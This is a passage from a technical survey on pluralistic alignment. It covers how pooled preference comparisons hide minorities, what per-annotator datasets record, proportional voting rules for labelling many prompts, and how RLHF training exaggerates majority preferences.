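Anonymous judgments are ambiguous even on a single prompt. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) identifies which kinds of disagreement can produce the same votes. A 60/40 split could come from 100 people who all waver and each pick the more popular response 60% of the time. It could also come from 60 people who firmly prefer one response and 40 who firmly prefer the other. Or 20 people could prefer the popular response while the other 80 have no preference and pick at random because they have to choose. In that last case, all 40 votes for the less popular response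 come from people with no preference, so there is no minority to represent.

Data collectors can separate these cases by asking the same person the same question again and by offering a "no preference" button.

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | People who would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 48% | 48% | 0% |
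| 60 firm against 40 firm | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 firm, 80 indifferent | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two disagreement rates is exactly half the lasting disagreement. They define lasting disagreement as the variance between people's average answers when choosing one response counts as +1 and choosing the other as −1. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's stable opinion. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make an unsure person appear to have a stable opinion. The paper's experiments use only synthetic data, so they don't show how serious this problem is.

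A second judgment from the same person can also improve training directly. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) seek a policy that maximizes the average benefit across all types of user. Anonymous comparisons cannot reveal this policy. The paper derives an approximate correction to direct preference optimisation that needs only one other judgment by the same user for each judgment in the data. Average benefit is a different goal from proportionality, but anonymous comparisons lack much the same information for both.

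### Identical comparisons, different favourites

Pooling comparisons across people can hide a group even with unlimited votes and consistent voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about LMArena, a public website that ranks language models. A visitor sends a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models, and votes for one. The site then fits Bradley–Terry scores to everyone's votes. The example has six models, a to f, and two possible populations of users.

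| Population | First choice | Share of people | Full rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | a | 60% | abcdef |
| Divided | f | 40% | fedcba |
| Mixed | a | 50% | abcfde, acdfeb, adefbc, adefcb, aebfdc (10% each) |
| Mixed | b | 30% | bcefad, bcefda, bedfac (10% each) |
| Mixed | c | 20% | cbdfea, cdafbe (10% each) |

In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins each of the fifteen pairs by 60% to 40%, so the Bradley–Terry scores rank the models from a to f. Suppose people try only the top three. In the mixed population, everyone finds their favourite among a, b and c. In the divided population, 40% of people find only the three models they like least. They exceed the one-third quota for three places, and they all prefer f to a, b and c, so this top three violates local stability.

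Including f as a precaution doesn't solve the problem. In the mixed population nobody ranks f higher than fourth, so it would waste a place. The same fifteen results could also come from a population in which 40% of people rank the models cfedba, 20% abcdef, and 40% abdefc. A top three of a, b and f would then fail, because 40% prefer c to all of them. A population like this exists for any chosen model. In it, 40% rank that model first and the others in reverse alphabetical order, 20% rank all six alphabetically, and 40% rank the chosen model last and the others alphabetically. So whichever three models a developer selects, the pooled results can't rule out that 40% of people prefer some other model to all three.

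Having each person compare f with a, f with b, and f with c is enough to tell the divided population from the mixed one. In both populations, f wins 40% of the votes in each comparison. In the divided population, the same 40% of people choose f all three times, while in the mixed population nobody does.

### What no method can recover from pooled comparisons

Kim and colleagues use this kind of example to show a limit of every training method that uses only pooled comparisons. Their proportionality axiom depends on the share of people who rank each option first, and pooled comparisons do not determine those shares. Suppose one population ranks three options, x, y and z, with a third of people choosing the order xyz, a third yxz and a third zxy. In another population, two thirds rank them xyz and one third zyx. In both populations, x beats y, x beats z, and y beats z, each by two to one. But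 x, y and z are the first choices of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 of people in the first population, and of 2/3, 0 and 1/3 in the second.

A method given the same data must produce the same policy, so it cannot match the first-choice shares in both cases. The best compromise gives x a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Every group then gets at least three quarters of the probability it is due, whichever population is real.

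The worst case gets much worse as the number of options grows. A policy's proportionality level is the smallest ratio, across all options, of an option's probability under the policy to its share of first choices. Kim and colleagues prove that with M options, no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee a level above 2/M for every population.

The proof uses uninformative comparisons, in which every pair of options splits people 50/50. The policy's probabilities over the M options add up to 1, so at least one option, y, gets no more than 1/M. The data are consistent with a population in which half the people rank y first and the other half rank it last, with the remaining options in every possible order. The first half's favourite then gets a probability of at most 1/M, so the ratio of that probability to their share of the population is at most 2/M.

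With two options the bound is 1, so pooled comparisons lose nothing relevant to this axiom. With ten options it is 0.2, and half the population might get its favourite only a tenth of the time. A policy that gives every option a probability of 1/M, without using any data, has a level of at least 1/M, because no group can be larger than the whole population. Pooled comparisons can therefore at most double the guarantee possible without data. A language model can give an enormous number of different responses to a prompt, so the guarantee is very weak unless someone first sorts the responses into a few kinds.

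Most real data are more informative than a 50/50 split on every pair. If an option loses to some rival by 70% to 30%, at most 30% of people can rank it first, because everyone who ranks it first would have voted for it. Kim and colleagues build their training method on these upper limits. The limits rule out some populations but usually leave many possible.

### How much more to ask each person

The extra information a developer needs depends on the guarantee. For first-choice shares, the developer only needs to show everyone all the options and ask which is best. The answers can be anonymous, because each one contains everything the axiom uses. If annotators can compare only two options at a time, finding one person's favourite among M options takes M − 1 comparisons, and the developer has to know that the same person made all of them.

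Checking local stability takes k comparisons per person for each rejected option, one against each of the k committee members. Those k answers must stay together, as in the test with f. Haghtalab and colleagues also use roughly k comparisons per person in a leaderboard method that satisfies an approximate version of local stability. The method chooses each comparison based on earlier answers, so they could not run it on LMArena's published votes and tested it on simulated users instead. The method also assumes that each user ranks the models the same way every time, although someone might prefer one model for poems and another for code.

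Checking proportionality for solid coalitions requires more information. Haghtalab and colleagues show that asking each sampled person to rank only k options is not enough to check it reliably for a committee of k. They take k + 1 leading options and construct k + 1 populations. The mix of rankings of any k options is the same in every population, but in each one a different leading option is the first choice of more than 1/(k + 1) of the people. Their version of the axiom requires that option to have a seat. A committee made up of k of the leading options therefore violates the axiom in exactly one population, and nobody can tell from the answers whether that population is the real one.

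Full rankings of all the options remove these ambiguities but require more work from each person. Ranking six options takes up to ten comparisons, and ranking twenty takes up to 62. The approval axioms require less work per option, but each person still has to mark the whole pool, and the data must link all of that person's marks. For decisions on successive prompts, each person's judgments must carry the same identifier across prompts, and several people have to judge each prompt.

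### What current datasets record

Older datasets often don't link each judgment to the person who made it. HH, which Anthropic released in 2022, has 169,352 comparisons by 115 people but does not show who made which. HelpSteer2 first gave only the mean of five annotators' scores. On a five-point scale, a mean of 3 could come from five 3s, or from two 1s, one 3 and two 5s. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues for releasing each annotator's preferences, notes that a later version of HelpSteer2 includes the individual annotations. Individual scores show a split on one prompt, but finding out whether the same people are in the minority on every prompt also requires identifiers that persist across prompts.

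Several newer datasets have such identifiers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries, and compares it with PRISM, a 2024 dataset with participants from 75 countries. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 530 PRISM participants again after two years and linked their new judgments to their old profiles. For *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) recorded what players of interactive stories wanted to happen next.

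| Dataset | People | Judgments per person | Form of judgment | Prompts judged by several people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | median of 19 | scores for up to four responses | none |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | median of 67 | best of four responses | 2,582 prompts with at least 10 people each |
| PRISM-X (2026) | 530 | about 128, of several kinds | choices, rankings and scores for four models | none |
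| Rushes (2026) | 8,167 | mean of 5.4 | best of about four story options | shared decision points in six stories |

PRISM's identifiers link each person's judgments, but participants wrote their own prompts, so the data don't show how two people would have judged the same responses. PRISM-X has the same limitation. Its participants ranked four models in each of four conversations, but one model was fine-tuned to each person's earlier judgments and another received a description of the person, so no two people ranked quite the same options.

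Community Alignment fits the axioms best because it combines long individual records with prompts that at least ten people judged. But a person's choice of the best of four responses does not show whether they would also have accepted the second best, and the approval axioms depend on that information. The median person also made only 67 judgments, spread over many prompts, which is slightly more than the number of comparisons it can take to rank twenty responses to a single prompt.

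Many players face the same decision in the *Rushes* stories, but most leave only a short record because they make about five choices each. The players were also volunteers from an Xbox testing programme who used an English interface, and people's taste in adventure plots may be a weak predictor of which chatbot answers they want.

Some projects record demographic groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people across 22 groups defined by location, age, ethnicity and political affiliation to judge 28 models. These labels help when the relevant group is known in advance, but justified representation does not depend on them. People who share a preference, such as liking emojis, may come from all 22 groups.

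### Filling the gaps with predictions

Each annotator can judge only a few prompts, so developers may want to predict the missing judgments, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. In tests on *Rushes*, the best method that used players' earlier choices predicted 37.7% of their later ones. A baseline that used only the options' popularity reached 36.4%, and GPT-5 with each player's history reached 34.2%. Kirk and colleagues found that people liked a model trained on individual preferences only marginally more than one trained on everybody's pooled preferences. Both results may partly reflect how little data there was on each person. They suggest that a few judgments are a weak basis for assigning someone to a group, though they don't rule out large groups with shared tastes.

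Simulated annotators are a riskier substitute. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant in the same experiment. The simulation reproduced the overall ranking of the models, but it predicted individual judgments far less well than people's own consistency would allow, and the simulated users were much more alike than the real ones. A developer who checked only the totals would find the simulation convincing, even if a minority in it was too small or missing. *PLURAL* (2026) starts from the survey answers of 2,000 real people, but a language model turns those answers into prompts with preferred and dispreferred responses, so the preferences are inferences about what each person would choose.

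### Options nobody was shown

Even perfect records cannot show support for a kind of response that no annotator saw. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between responses written to express different values. In every country, people's choices ranged widely from secular to traditional values, and from self-expression to security. The default English responses of 21 language models clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

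Developers usually create the options for annotators by sampling several responses from a model. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average across models, only 15% of sets of four responses made this way included one that expressed traditional values. When a set had none, people who wanted such a response had to choose among the others, and their judgments looked like support for something they didn't want. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used this approach for Community Alignment, adding one ordinary response to each opening set.

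## Proportional decisions across many prompts

Peters's proposal turns each prompt into a round of voting. One response wins the round, and the voting rule takes account of who won earlier rounds. This format fits preference datasets, which consist of many prompts with a few responses each, but it applies to any group that chooses repeatedly. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) describes friends who go out for dinner every week. If the restaurant with the most votes always wins, a third of the friends can send everyone to the same pizza place every time, even if all the others hate pizza, as long as the others never agree on an alternative.

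### What a group can claim

Annotators cast a separate approval ballot for each prompt. A group agrees on a prompt if all its members approve a common response, and it wins the prompt if at least one member approves the winning response. Under the definitions that Chandak and colleagues use, a group that makes up a share s of the annotators and agrees on k prompts can claim ℓ = ⌊s·k⌋ decisions, where the brackets mean rounding down. The three axioms differ in what satisfies the claim:

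- JR requires every group with a claim of at least 1 to win at least one prompt.
- PJR requires every group to win at least ℓ prompts.
- EJR requires at least one member of every group to approve the winning response on at least ℓ prompts.

*Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) gives the example of a quarter of the voters agreeing in twelve rounds. PJR requires this group to win at least three rounds, a quarter of twelve, however many rounds there are in total. The wins can come in any rounds, including ones in which the group disagrees, and different members may approve different winners.

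As in committee elections, that last freedom can leave every member of a group with few wins, so EJR counts a single member's wins.

Each axiom also has a weak version, which protects only groups that agree on every prompt. The full versions matter more in practice, because people who all like emojis may still disagree about politics or poetry.

In a committee election, a group with two quotas needs only two shared options to claim two seats. For repeated decisions, a group's claim has to shrink when its members agree less often, because otherwise the claims can be impossible to meet. Consider a small version of a construction by Chandak and colleagues. Six annotators judge three prompts, so two people make up a quota. The first prompt has fifteen responses, one for each possible pair of annotators, and only that pair approves it. On the other two prompts, everyone approves a different response.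 Whichever responses win, at most two people approve the first winner and at most one approves each later winner, so at least two people approve no winner. Those two make up a quota and agreed on the first prompt, so an axiom modelled directly on committees would entitle them to one decision. Under the definitions above, they can claim only a third of a decision, which rounds down to zero.

### Phragmén's rule on five prompts

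Phragmén's rule again makes the supporters of each winner share one unit of load. For each prompt, it picks the response that leaves the lowest load on the supporters who share its unit. Supporters whose load is already above that level take no share. People who have won many times carry more load, which makes their next win harder.

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators always approve the plain response and the other 40 always approve the one with emojis. Each time the plain response wins, it adds 1/60 to the load of each of its 60 supporters. Each time the emoji response wins, it adds 1/40 to the load of each of its 40 supporters.

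| Prompt | Load per supporter if plain wins | Load per supporter if emojis win | Winner | Load on each of the sixty afterwards | Load on each of the forty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.025 | plain | 0.017 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.025 | emojis | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.050 | plain | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.050 | plain, after a tie | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.050 | emojis | 0.050 | 0.050 |

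Plain responses win three prompts and emojis win two. If the tie had gone the other way, the plain response would have won the fifth prompt and the totals would be the same. Everyone has a load of 0.05 after the five prompts, so the pattern can repeat, and after 100 prompts the forty have won 40.

When the members of a 40% minority change from prompt to prompt, the rule may not give the minority 40% of the decisions. In the rotating population described earlier, five teams of twenty take turns being in the minority, two at a time. If the minority pairs are AB, CD, EA, BC, DE, AC, BD, CE, DA and EB, in that order, the loads stay close together and the majority wins all ten prompts. A different order can change the result. If team A is in the minority on each of the first three prompts, with B, then C, then D, the minority wins the third.

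### What each rule must know in advance

Chandak and colleagues prove that Phragmén's rule satisfies PJR, including for groups that agree on only some prompts. To see why, suppose 25 of 100 annotators agree on twelve prompts but win at most two prompts in total. Their combined load then never exceeds two units. On each of the twelve prompts, the rule could pick their shared response and leave them with an average load of at most 3/25, or 0.12. If it picks a different response, the people who share the new load must therefore end up with a load of 0.12 or less.

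If the 25 annotators won at most two of the twelve prompts, the other 75 would have to carry all the load from the remaining prompts, which is at least ten units. But each of the 75 can take on at most 0.12 units from these prompts, or nine units in total, so the 25 must win at least three prompts.

Phragmén's rule is online, so it can decide each prompt without information about later ones, even how many there will be. But it fails EJR, including the weak version. Suppose ten annotators judge ten prompts, and on each prompt three of them approve a and b, four approve a and c, two approve b and c, and one approves only b. The rule alternates between a and b. Six annotators approve c every time, so EJR requires at least one of them to approve six of the winners, but each approves only five.

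The Method of Equal Shares does satisfy weak EJR. With the same budgets as before, each decision costs n/T, where n is the number of annotators and T the number of prompts, so the developer must know T at the start. The method can fail groups that agree on only some prompts. Suppose 100 annotators judge ten prompts, so each decision costs 10. On the first seven prompts, seventy people want a and thirty want b. On the last three, the seventy want c and the thirty all want different things. The seventy buy a seven times and run out of money. The thirty still have their whole budget, but none of them can afford a decision alone. The rule stops, and the standard ways of finishing the sequence choose c for the last three prompts. The thirty agreed on seven prompts and could claim two decisions, but they get none. Phragmén's rule would give them the third and sixth prompts.

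Thiele's rule, PAV, satisfies full EJR if all the ballots are available before the first decision. Chandak and colleagues cite a proof that no rule can satisfy full EJR if each decision must be made before the later ballots are available, even when the number of prompts is known in advance. As with committees, a search that makes one change at a time also satisfies full EJR and runs quickly.

| Rule | Needed before the first decision | Groups that agree on every prompt | Groups that agree on some prompts |
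|---|---|---|---|
| Phragmén | nothing | PJR | PJR |
| Equal Shares | number of prompts | EJR | can fail even JR |
| PAV | all ballots | EJR | EJR |

Seeing all the ballots before deciding can also give some voters more wins without taking any from others. Chandak and colleagues describe seven voters and seven rounds, in which five voters want b every time. The other two both want a in the first two rounds, and after that each wants something nobody else does. Phragmén's rule and Equal Shares choose b five times and then give each of the two one late win. Choosing a in the first two rounds and b in the rest would give the two voters two wins each, and the other five would still get five.

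A developer building a training set usually has all the judgments before merging them, so the information PAV needs is easy to provide. As with committees, the stronger axiom EJR+ is also a more practical target. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) describes a version for repeated decisions that a fast rule always satisfies and that anyone with the ballots can check quickly. By contrast, checking JR, PJR or EJR for repeated decisions is coNP-complete. Online rules matter more when decisions take effect as they are made, for instance when models of different people's preferences vote on what an AI system should do next.

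### Missing ballots, held-back approvals and unequal prompts

The guarantees mean little if annotators judge different prompts. A group agrees on a prompt only if all its members approved the same response, so a single member who never saw the prompt prevents agreement. In Community Alignment, a group of ten among the 3,603 annotators would have to agree on 361 prompts to be entitled to a single decision, but the median annotator made only 67 judgments. Any sequence of winners could therefore satisfy PJR almost automatically on such data. To make PJR meaningful, a developer would need either a smaller panel that judges every prompt or reliable predictions of the missing ballots.

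People can also gain under proportional rules by hiding what they like. Suppose five other prompts come before the five emoji prompts, and each has a response that all 100 annotators approve. If everyone is honest, they share the load of the first five decisions equally, and emojis win two of the next five prompts as before. If the forty leave the first five ballots blank, the same responses still win, but the sixty carry all the load, and emojis win four of the next five prompts. Borodin and Lueger prove that under Phragmén's rule and Equal Shares, nobody can improve the decision on the current prompt by misreporting. The forty gain only on later prompts, so paid annotators who don't know what comes next have little reason to try this.

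The axioms also count every prompt equally, which is a more basic difficulty. A group that repeatedly loses decisions about emojis builds up priority, and the rule may let it use that priority on a medical question where the group is wrong. A developer could avoid this by applying the rule only to questions of taste and value, but would first have to sort the prompts. Chandak and colleagues suggest extending the model to give some decisions more weight than others.

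### Countries voting on crash dilemmas

The Moral Machine experiment described earlier also shows what proportional rules can change and what they cost. Chandak and colleagues used countries as voters because each respondent had answered only about 13 dilemmas, too few to train an accurate model of one person. They trained models for the 197 countries with more than 100 responses, and the combined model on 100 responses from each. They then ran 100 rounds with 100 possible outcomes each, drawn from the 500 outcomes on which the country models disagreed most. Each country approved only the outcome that its model ranked first. Peters presented these results:

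| Method | Average share of decisions a country approved | Inequality between countries (Gini) |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals wins | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Combined model | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Phragmén | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Equal Shares | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| PAV | 0.51 | 0.16 |

The proportional rules cut inequality by about half or more, but the average country got its first choice in 47 to 51 rounds instead of 59. The size of this drop depends heavily on the preferences. When the dilemmas were chosen at random, the country models mostly agreed, so there was little for the rules to share out. Chandak and colleagues also applied the rules to US election ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado, where PAV produced more equal outcomes than majority voting with almost no loss in average satisfaction.

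Each country had one vote in the experiment, whatever its population, so the results were proportional among countries rather than people. The votes were also predictions. The experiment ended with the list of decisions, and nobody trained another model on them.

### When annotators rank the responses

A ranking shows which responses someone prefers, but not which they would accept. Hazon and colleagues deal with this by trying every possible cutoff. A cutoff of two, for example, treats each annotator's top two responses as approved. One sequence of winners must then satisfy the axiom for all cutoffs at once. Whether such a sequence always exists depends on how freely the cutoffs may vary.

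| Cutoff | Groups that agree on every prompt | Groups that agree on some prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone on all prompts | PJR, if the number of prompts is known | PJR, if all rankings are known |
| The same for everyone, but may change between prompts | PJR, if the number of prompts is known | not even JR |
| Separate for each person and prompt | not even JR | not even JR |

Proportionality for solid coalitions follows the same pattern, except that for groups that are solid on every prompt, an online rule can guarantee it under either kind of common cutoff. The rule for PJR in the middle row is a version of Equal Shares and runs fast. The only known rule for the top right entry checks every possible group of annotators, which is impractical for more than a few dozen people.

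Which responses should win can depend on the number of prompts. Suppose four annotators have different favourites but all rank a compromise, x, second. If there are two prompts, at least two favourites never win. With a cutoff of two, the annotators who prefer those favourites all approve x, and any two of them make up a quota, so x must win once. If there are four prompts, each annotator is a quota. With a cutoff of one, each favourite must win once, so x can't win. Without knowing whether there will be two or four prompts, we can't design a rule that always chooses correctly between x and the favourites in the first two.

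No version of EJR can be guaranteed for rankings, however much information the rule has. Suppose there are two annotators and at least two prompts, with the same three responses each time. One annotator ranks them a, b, c and the other c, b, a. With a cutoff of one, each annotator approves only their top response. Each is half of the population and can claim at least one decision, so a and c must both win at some point. With a cutoff of two, both annotators approve b on every prompt, so together they can claim every decision, and EJR requires one of them to approve every winner. Neither does, because the first annotator does not approve c and the second does not approve a. PJR avoids this conflict because it only requires each winner to be approved by someone in the group, and between them the two annotators approve all three responses.

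This example needs three responses, while most preference data compare only two. With two responses, EJR for groups that agree on every prompt is the same as PJR if everyone has the same cutoff. Hazon and colleagues give a simple online rule for this case. Before each prompt, every annotator receives 1/n of a unit of money. The response whose supporters hold the most money wins, and those supporters pay one unit, or all they have if that is less. In any run of consecutive prompts, each group wins at least its share, rounded down. The emoji lovers would win at least two of any five consecutive prompts. With four responses, as in Community Alignment, a similar rule that needs the number of prompts in advance falls at most one decision short of PJR, even with individual cutoffs. It uses only first choices, which is what that dataset records.

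An even simpler method is serial dictatorship, in which annotators take turns and each picks the winner for one prompt. Hazon and colleagues prove that it satisfies PJR for all cutoffs whenever the number of prompts is a multiple of the number of annotators, n. If r prompts are left over after the last full cycle, a group can fall short by up to r(n − r)/n decisions, rounded down. With 100 annotators, the shortfall is zero after 1,000 prompts and at most 25 after 1,050. No rule can guarantee a smaller shortfall for every set of rankings. But serial dictatorship ignores compromises, and in simulations by Chandak and colleagues it gave voters the lowest average satisfaction of the rules tested.

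Ordinary data collection often resembles serial dictatorship, because a single annotator judges each prompt and their choice becomes the label. If everyone labels the same number of prompts, the labels are close to proportional without a voting rule. But a model trained on balanced data can still behave like a majority vote. The combined Moral Machine model, trained on an equal number of responses per country, made the same decision as majority voting in 84% of rounds.

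### What training does to proportional labels

Whether a prompt goes to emojis depends on the order in which Phragmén's rule reaches the prompts, so it can't be predicted from the prompt's text. As explained earlier, a reward model fitted to these labels learns the same score gap as it would from the original comparisons, g = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Next, developers train the policy π to maximize

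Σ π(y)·r(y) − λ · Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where r(y) is the score of response y and π₀ is the starting model, known as the reference policy. The penalty weight λ equals 1/β in the notation used earlier.

If λ is zero, the policy always gives the plain response, however small the gap. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this result "preference collapse".

If λ is positive, the best policy is the one where moving a little probability between the two responses no longer helps. That happens when r(y) − λ·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same for both. If the reference policy is uniform, giving each response half the probability, this means

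ln(π(plain)/π(emojis)) = g/λ, and so π(plain)/π(emojis) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/λ).

Training therefore raises the annotators' odds of 1.5 to 1 to the power 1/λ.

| Penalty weight λ | Odds of plain to emojis | Plain | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.01 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general form of this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and report that developers typically choose weights between 0.01 and 0.1. At a weight of 0.1, a response that 20% of people prefer would appear about once in a million answers.

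The reference policy can change these figures greatly. With a weight of 0.1, a starting model that used emojis in 90% of responses would end up using them in about 13%, while one that used them in 99% would end up using them in 63%, well above the group's share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cautions that the ideal policy is not always more concentrated than human responses. In practice, training may also not reach the ideal policy.

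Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty, which both keeps the policy near the reference and keeps probability spread out. They give each effect its own weight. With a weight of 1 on spreading out and a uniform reference, the policy matches the 60/40 split no matter how small the weight on staying near the reference is. But when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, the best results came from a setting between the usual one and the fully proportional one, because response quality fell as the spread increased. One possible reason they give is that some disagreement in the data is error, which a proportional policy reproduces along with real differences in taste. Other methods, such as that of Kim and colleagues, build the policy to be proportional from the start.

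Proportionality could survive strong optimisation if the decisions depended on a visible feature of the prompts. Suppose 40% of prompts were casual messages and the developer decided exactly those in favour of the emoji lovers. The labels would then be consistent within each kind of prompt, so a reward model could learn to favour emojis in casual messages and plain text elsewhere. Strong optimisation would reinforce this pattern and keep the 40% share. None of the rules in this section takes such patterns into account, and a developer who imposed such a pattern would be deciding where each group gets its way.

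In 2024, Peters called for a test of whether proportional labels survive training, but no published experiment appears to have trained a language model on labels chosen proportionally across prompts. The closest is *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). Sana, Wu and Wells fine-tuned Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters on the preferences of a panel of 145 PRISM annotators that matched the US population on seven characteristics, such as age, education and religion. They judged the models against 75 principles drawn up by a separate representative panel of Americans. Models trained on the annotator panel consistently ranked above models trained on all the annotators. This is evidence that the choice of annotators matters, but the training still pooled the panel's comparisons, so a minority within the panel had no added protection.

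Another option is to apply the voting rule while the system is answering, so that later training can't undo its decisions. Peters suggests giving several language models different instructions and using Phragmén's rule to choose each next word fragment from the ones they propose. With n models, this takes at least n times as much computation as using one, and the models influence one another through the shared text. For example, a model told to use emojis may stop proposing them after hundreds of words without any, because an emoji would no longer fit the answer's style.

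## Answer probabilities in proportion to the population

A language model normally samples its answers, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers can therefore divide probability among answers instead of allocating seats or rounds. Standard training exaggerates a majority's lead, so developers have to aim for proportional shares directly.

### A randomly chosen person's favourite

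The simplest way to get proportional probabilities is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and chooses that person's favourite option. Each option's probability then equals the share of people who rank it first. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, random dictatorships are the only voting rules using chance under which nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking and no option can win if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. Brandt (2017) describes this theorem in *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of such rules.

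Random dictatorship leaves the majority worse off than majority rule does. If two people want a and one wants b, majority rule satisfies two thirds of them. Random dictatorship satisfies each of the two with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3, so on average it satisfies 5/9 of them. Brandt also warns that the draw can produce an outcome that most people strongly oppose.

Kim and colleagues turn proportional probability into an axiom with degrees, called α-population-proportional alignment (α-PPA). If w(y) is the share of people who rank option y first and π(y) is its probability under the policy, the axiom requires

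π(y) ≥ α · w(y) for every option y.

The largest α for which this holds is the proportionality level defined earlier. Random dictatorship always has a level of 1. A policy that always gives the same answer has a level of 0, unless everyone ranks that answer first. A method satisfies the axiom if its level is above zero for every population, though the level may vary between populations.

Justified representation guarantees a group something in a fixed set, and the group can check that it is there. But with 100 annotators and five seats, a group of 19 falls below the quota of 20 and may get nothing. PPA has no quota, so at a level of 0.8 the same group would get its favourite at least 15% of the time. The drawback is that larger groups are no longer certain to get something, because PPA only affects how likely their favourite is to appear.

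The two axioms also define groups differently. Under JR, a group's members must approve a common option, so the forty annotators who wanted answers that admit uncertainty had no claim when they were split across ten wordings. Each wording is the favourite of 4% of annotators, so PPA guarantees it a probability of at least 0.04α, and the ten wordings together get at least 0.4α. But PPA depends only on first choices, so someone who likes a best and b almost as much counts only in favour of a.

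### Estimating shares from the worst contest

Random dictatorship needs to know people's favourites, which pooled comparisons don't reveal. As explained earlier, the comparisons do put an upper limit on each option's share of first choices. Kim and colleagues take this limit from the option's worst contest:

u(y) = the smallest value of P(y ≻ y′) over all rivals y′.

The method then makes each option's probability proportional to its limit, π(y) = u(y) / Σu, where Σu is the sum of all the limits.

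Suppose 50% of people rank three options A > B > C, 30% rank them B > C > A, and 20% rank them C > B > A.

| Option | Support in each contest | u | Probability | Share who rank it first | Probability ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% against B, 50% against C | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| B | 50% against A, 80% against C | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 1.39 |
| C | 50% against A, 20% against B | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.83 |

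The limits add up to 1.2, and the policy's level is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. People who favour A or C get five sixths of the probability they are due, while those who favour B get more than their share.

B gets more than its share because the same comparisons could come from a population in which half the people have B as their favourite. This would happen if 30% ranked the options A, B, C, 20% ranked them A, C, B, and 50% ranked them B, C, A. A policy with level α in both populations must give A at least 0.5α, B at least 0.5α and C at least 0.2α. These add up to 1.2α, which cannot exceed 1, so no method could guarantee a level above about 0.83 from these comparisons.

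In general, every option's probability is at least 1/Σu times its true share, because that share is at most u. A developer can compute 1/Σu from the comparisons alone and publish it, without knowing the true shares.

Slocum and colleagues propose a method that weights the spread of answers separately. It matches a 60/40 split equally well when there are only two options. With more options, it follows the Bradley–Terry scores. In the example above, its proportional setting with a uniform starting model would give A 31%, B 48% and C 21%, so the half of the population that wants A would get less than two thirds of its share.

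### What the method guarantees

Kim and colleagues prove that their method is monotonic, meaning that if someone moves an option up their ranking and changes nothing else, its probability cannot fall. This is because the option's own limit cannot fall and no other option's limit can rise. The method is also Pareto efficient, meaning that if everyone prefers y to y′, then y′ never gets more probability than y. Under this method y′ gets none, because its support against y is zero.

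Another theorem bounds the level in terms of how the population divides. Let w₁ and w₂ be the largest and second-largest shares of first choices among M options. Choose any δ between 0 and 1, and let N be the number of options that never face a rival with support of δ or more. The level is then at least

1 / [(N − 1)(1 − w₁) + (1 − w₂) + (M − N)(1 − δ)].

The bracket is an upper bound on Σu. People who rank the most popular favourite first always vote for it, so every other option has a limit of at most 1 − w₁. The most popular favourite has a limit of at most 1 − w₂, for the same reason. An option that faces a rival with support of at least δ has a limit of at most 1 − δ. In the example, B has 80% support against C, so we can set δ = 0.8. The bracket is then 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.4, and the guaranteed level is 0.71, less than the actual 0.83.

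If every option except two loses unanimously to some rival, the level is 1. With only two options, the method is therefore the same as random dictatorship. With many options, no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M for every population, but typical results are better. In simulations with 20 options and 1,000 people whose rankings were noisy versions of a common one, 1/Σu averaged 0.34, compared with the 0.05 guaranteed by giving every option the same probability.

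People can still gain by lying about their preferences, but the method limits how much. Suppose 30% of people rank three options x, y, z, 45% rank them y, x, z, and 25% rank them z, x, y. The Borda winner is x, so RLHF without a penalty always answers x. If the 45% pretend to like x least, y becomes the Borda winner and the policy always answers y. Under the proportional method, the same lie raises the probability of y only from 36% to 45%.

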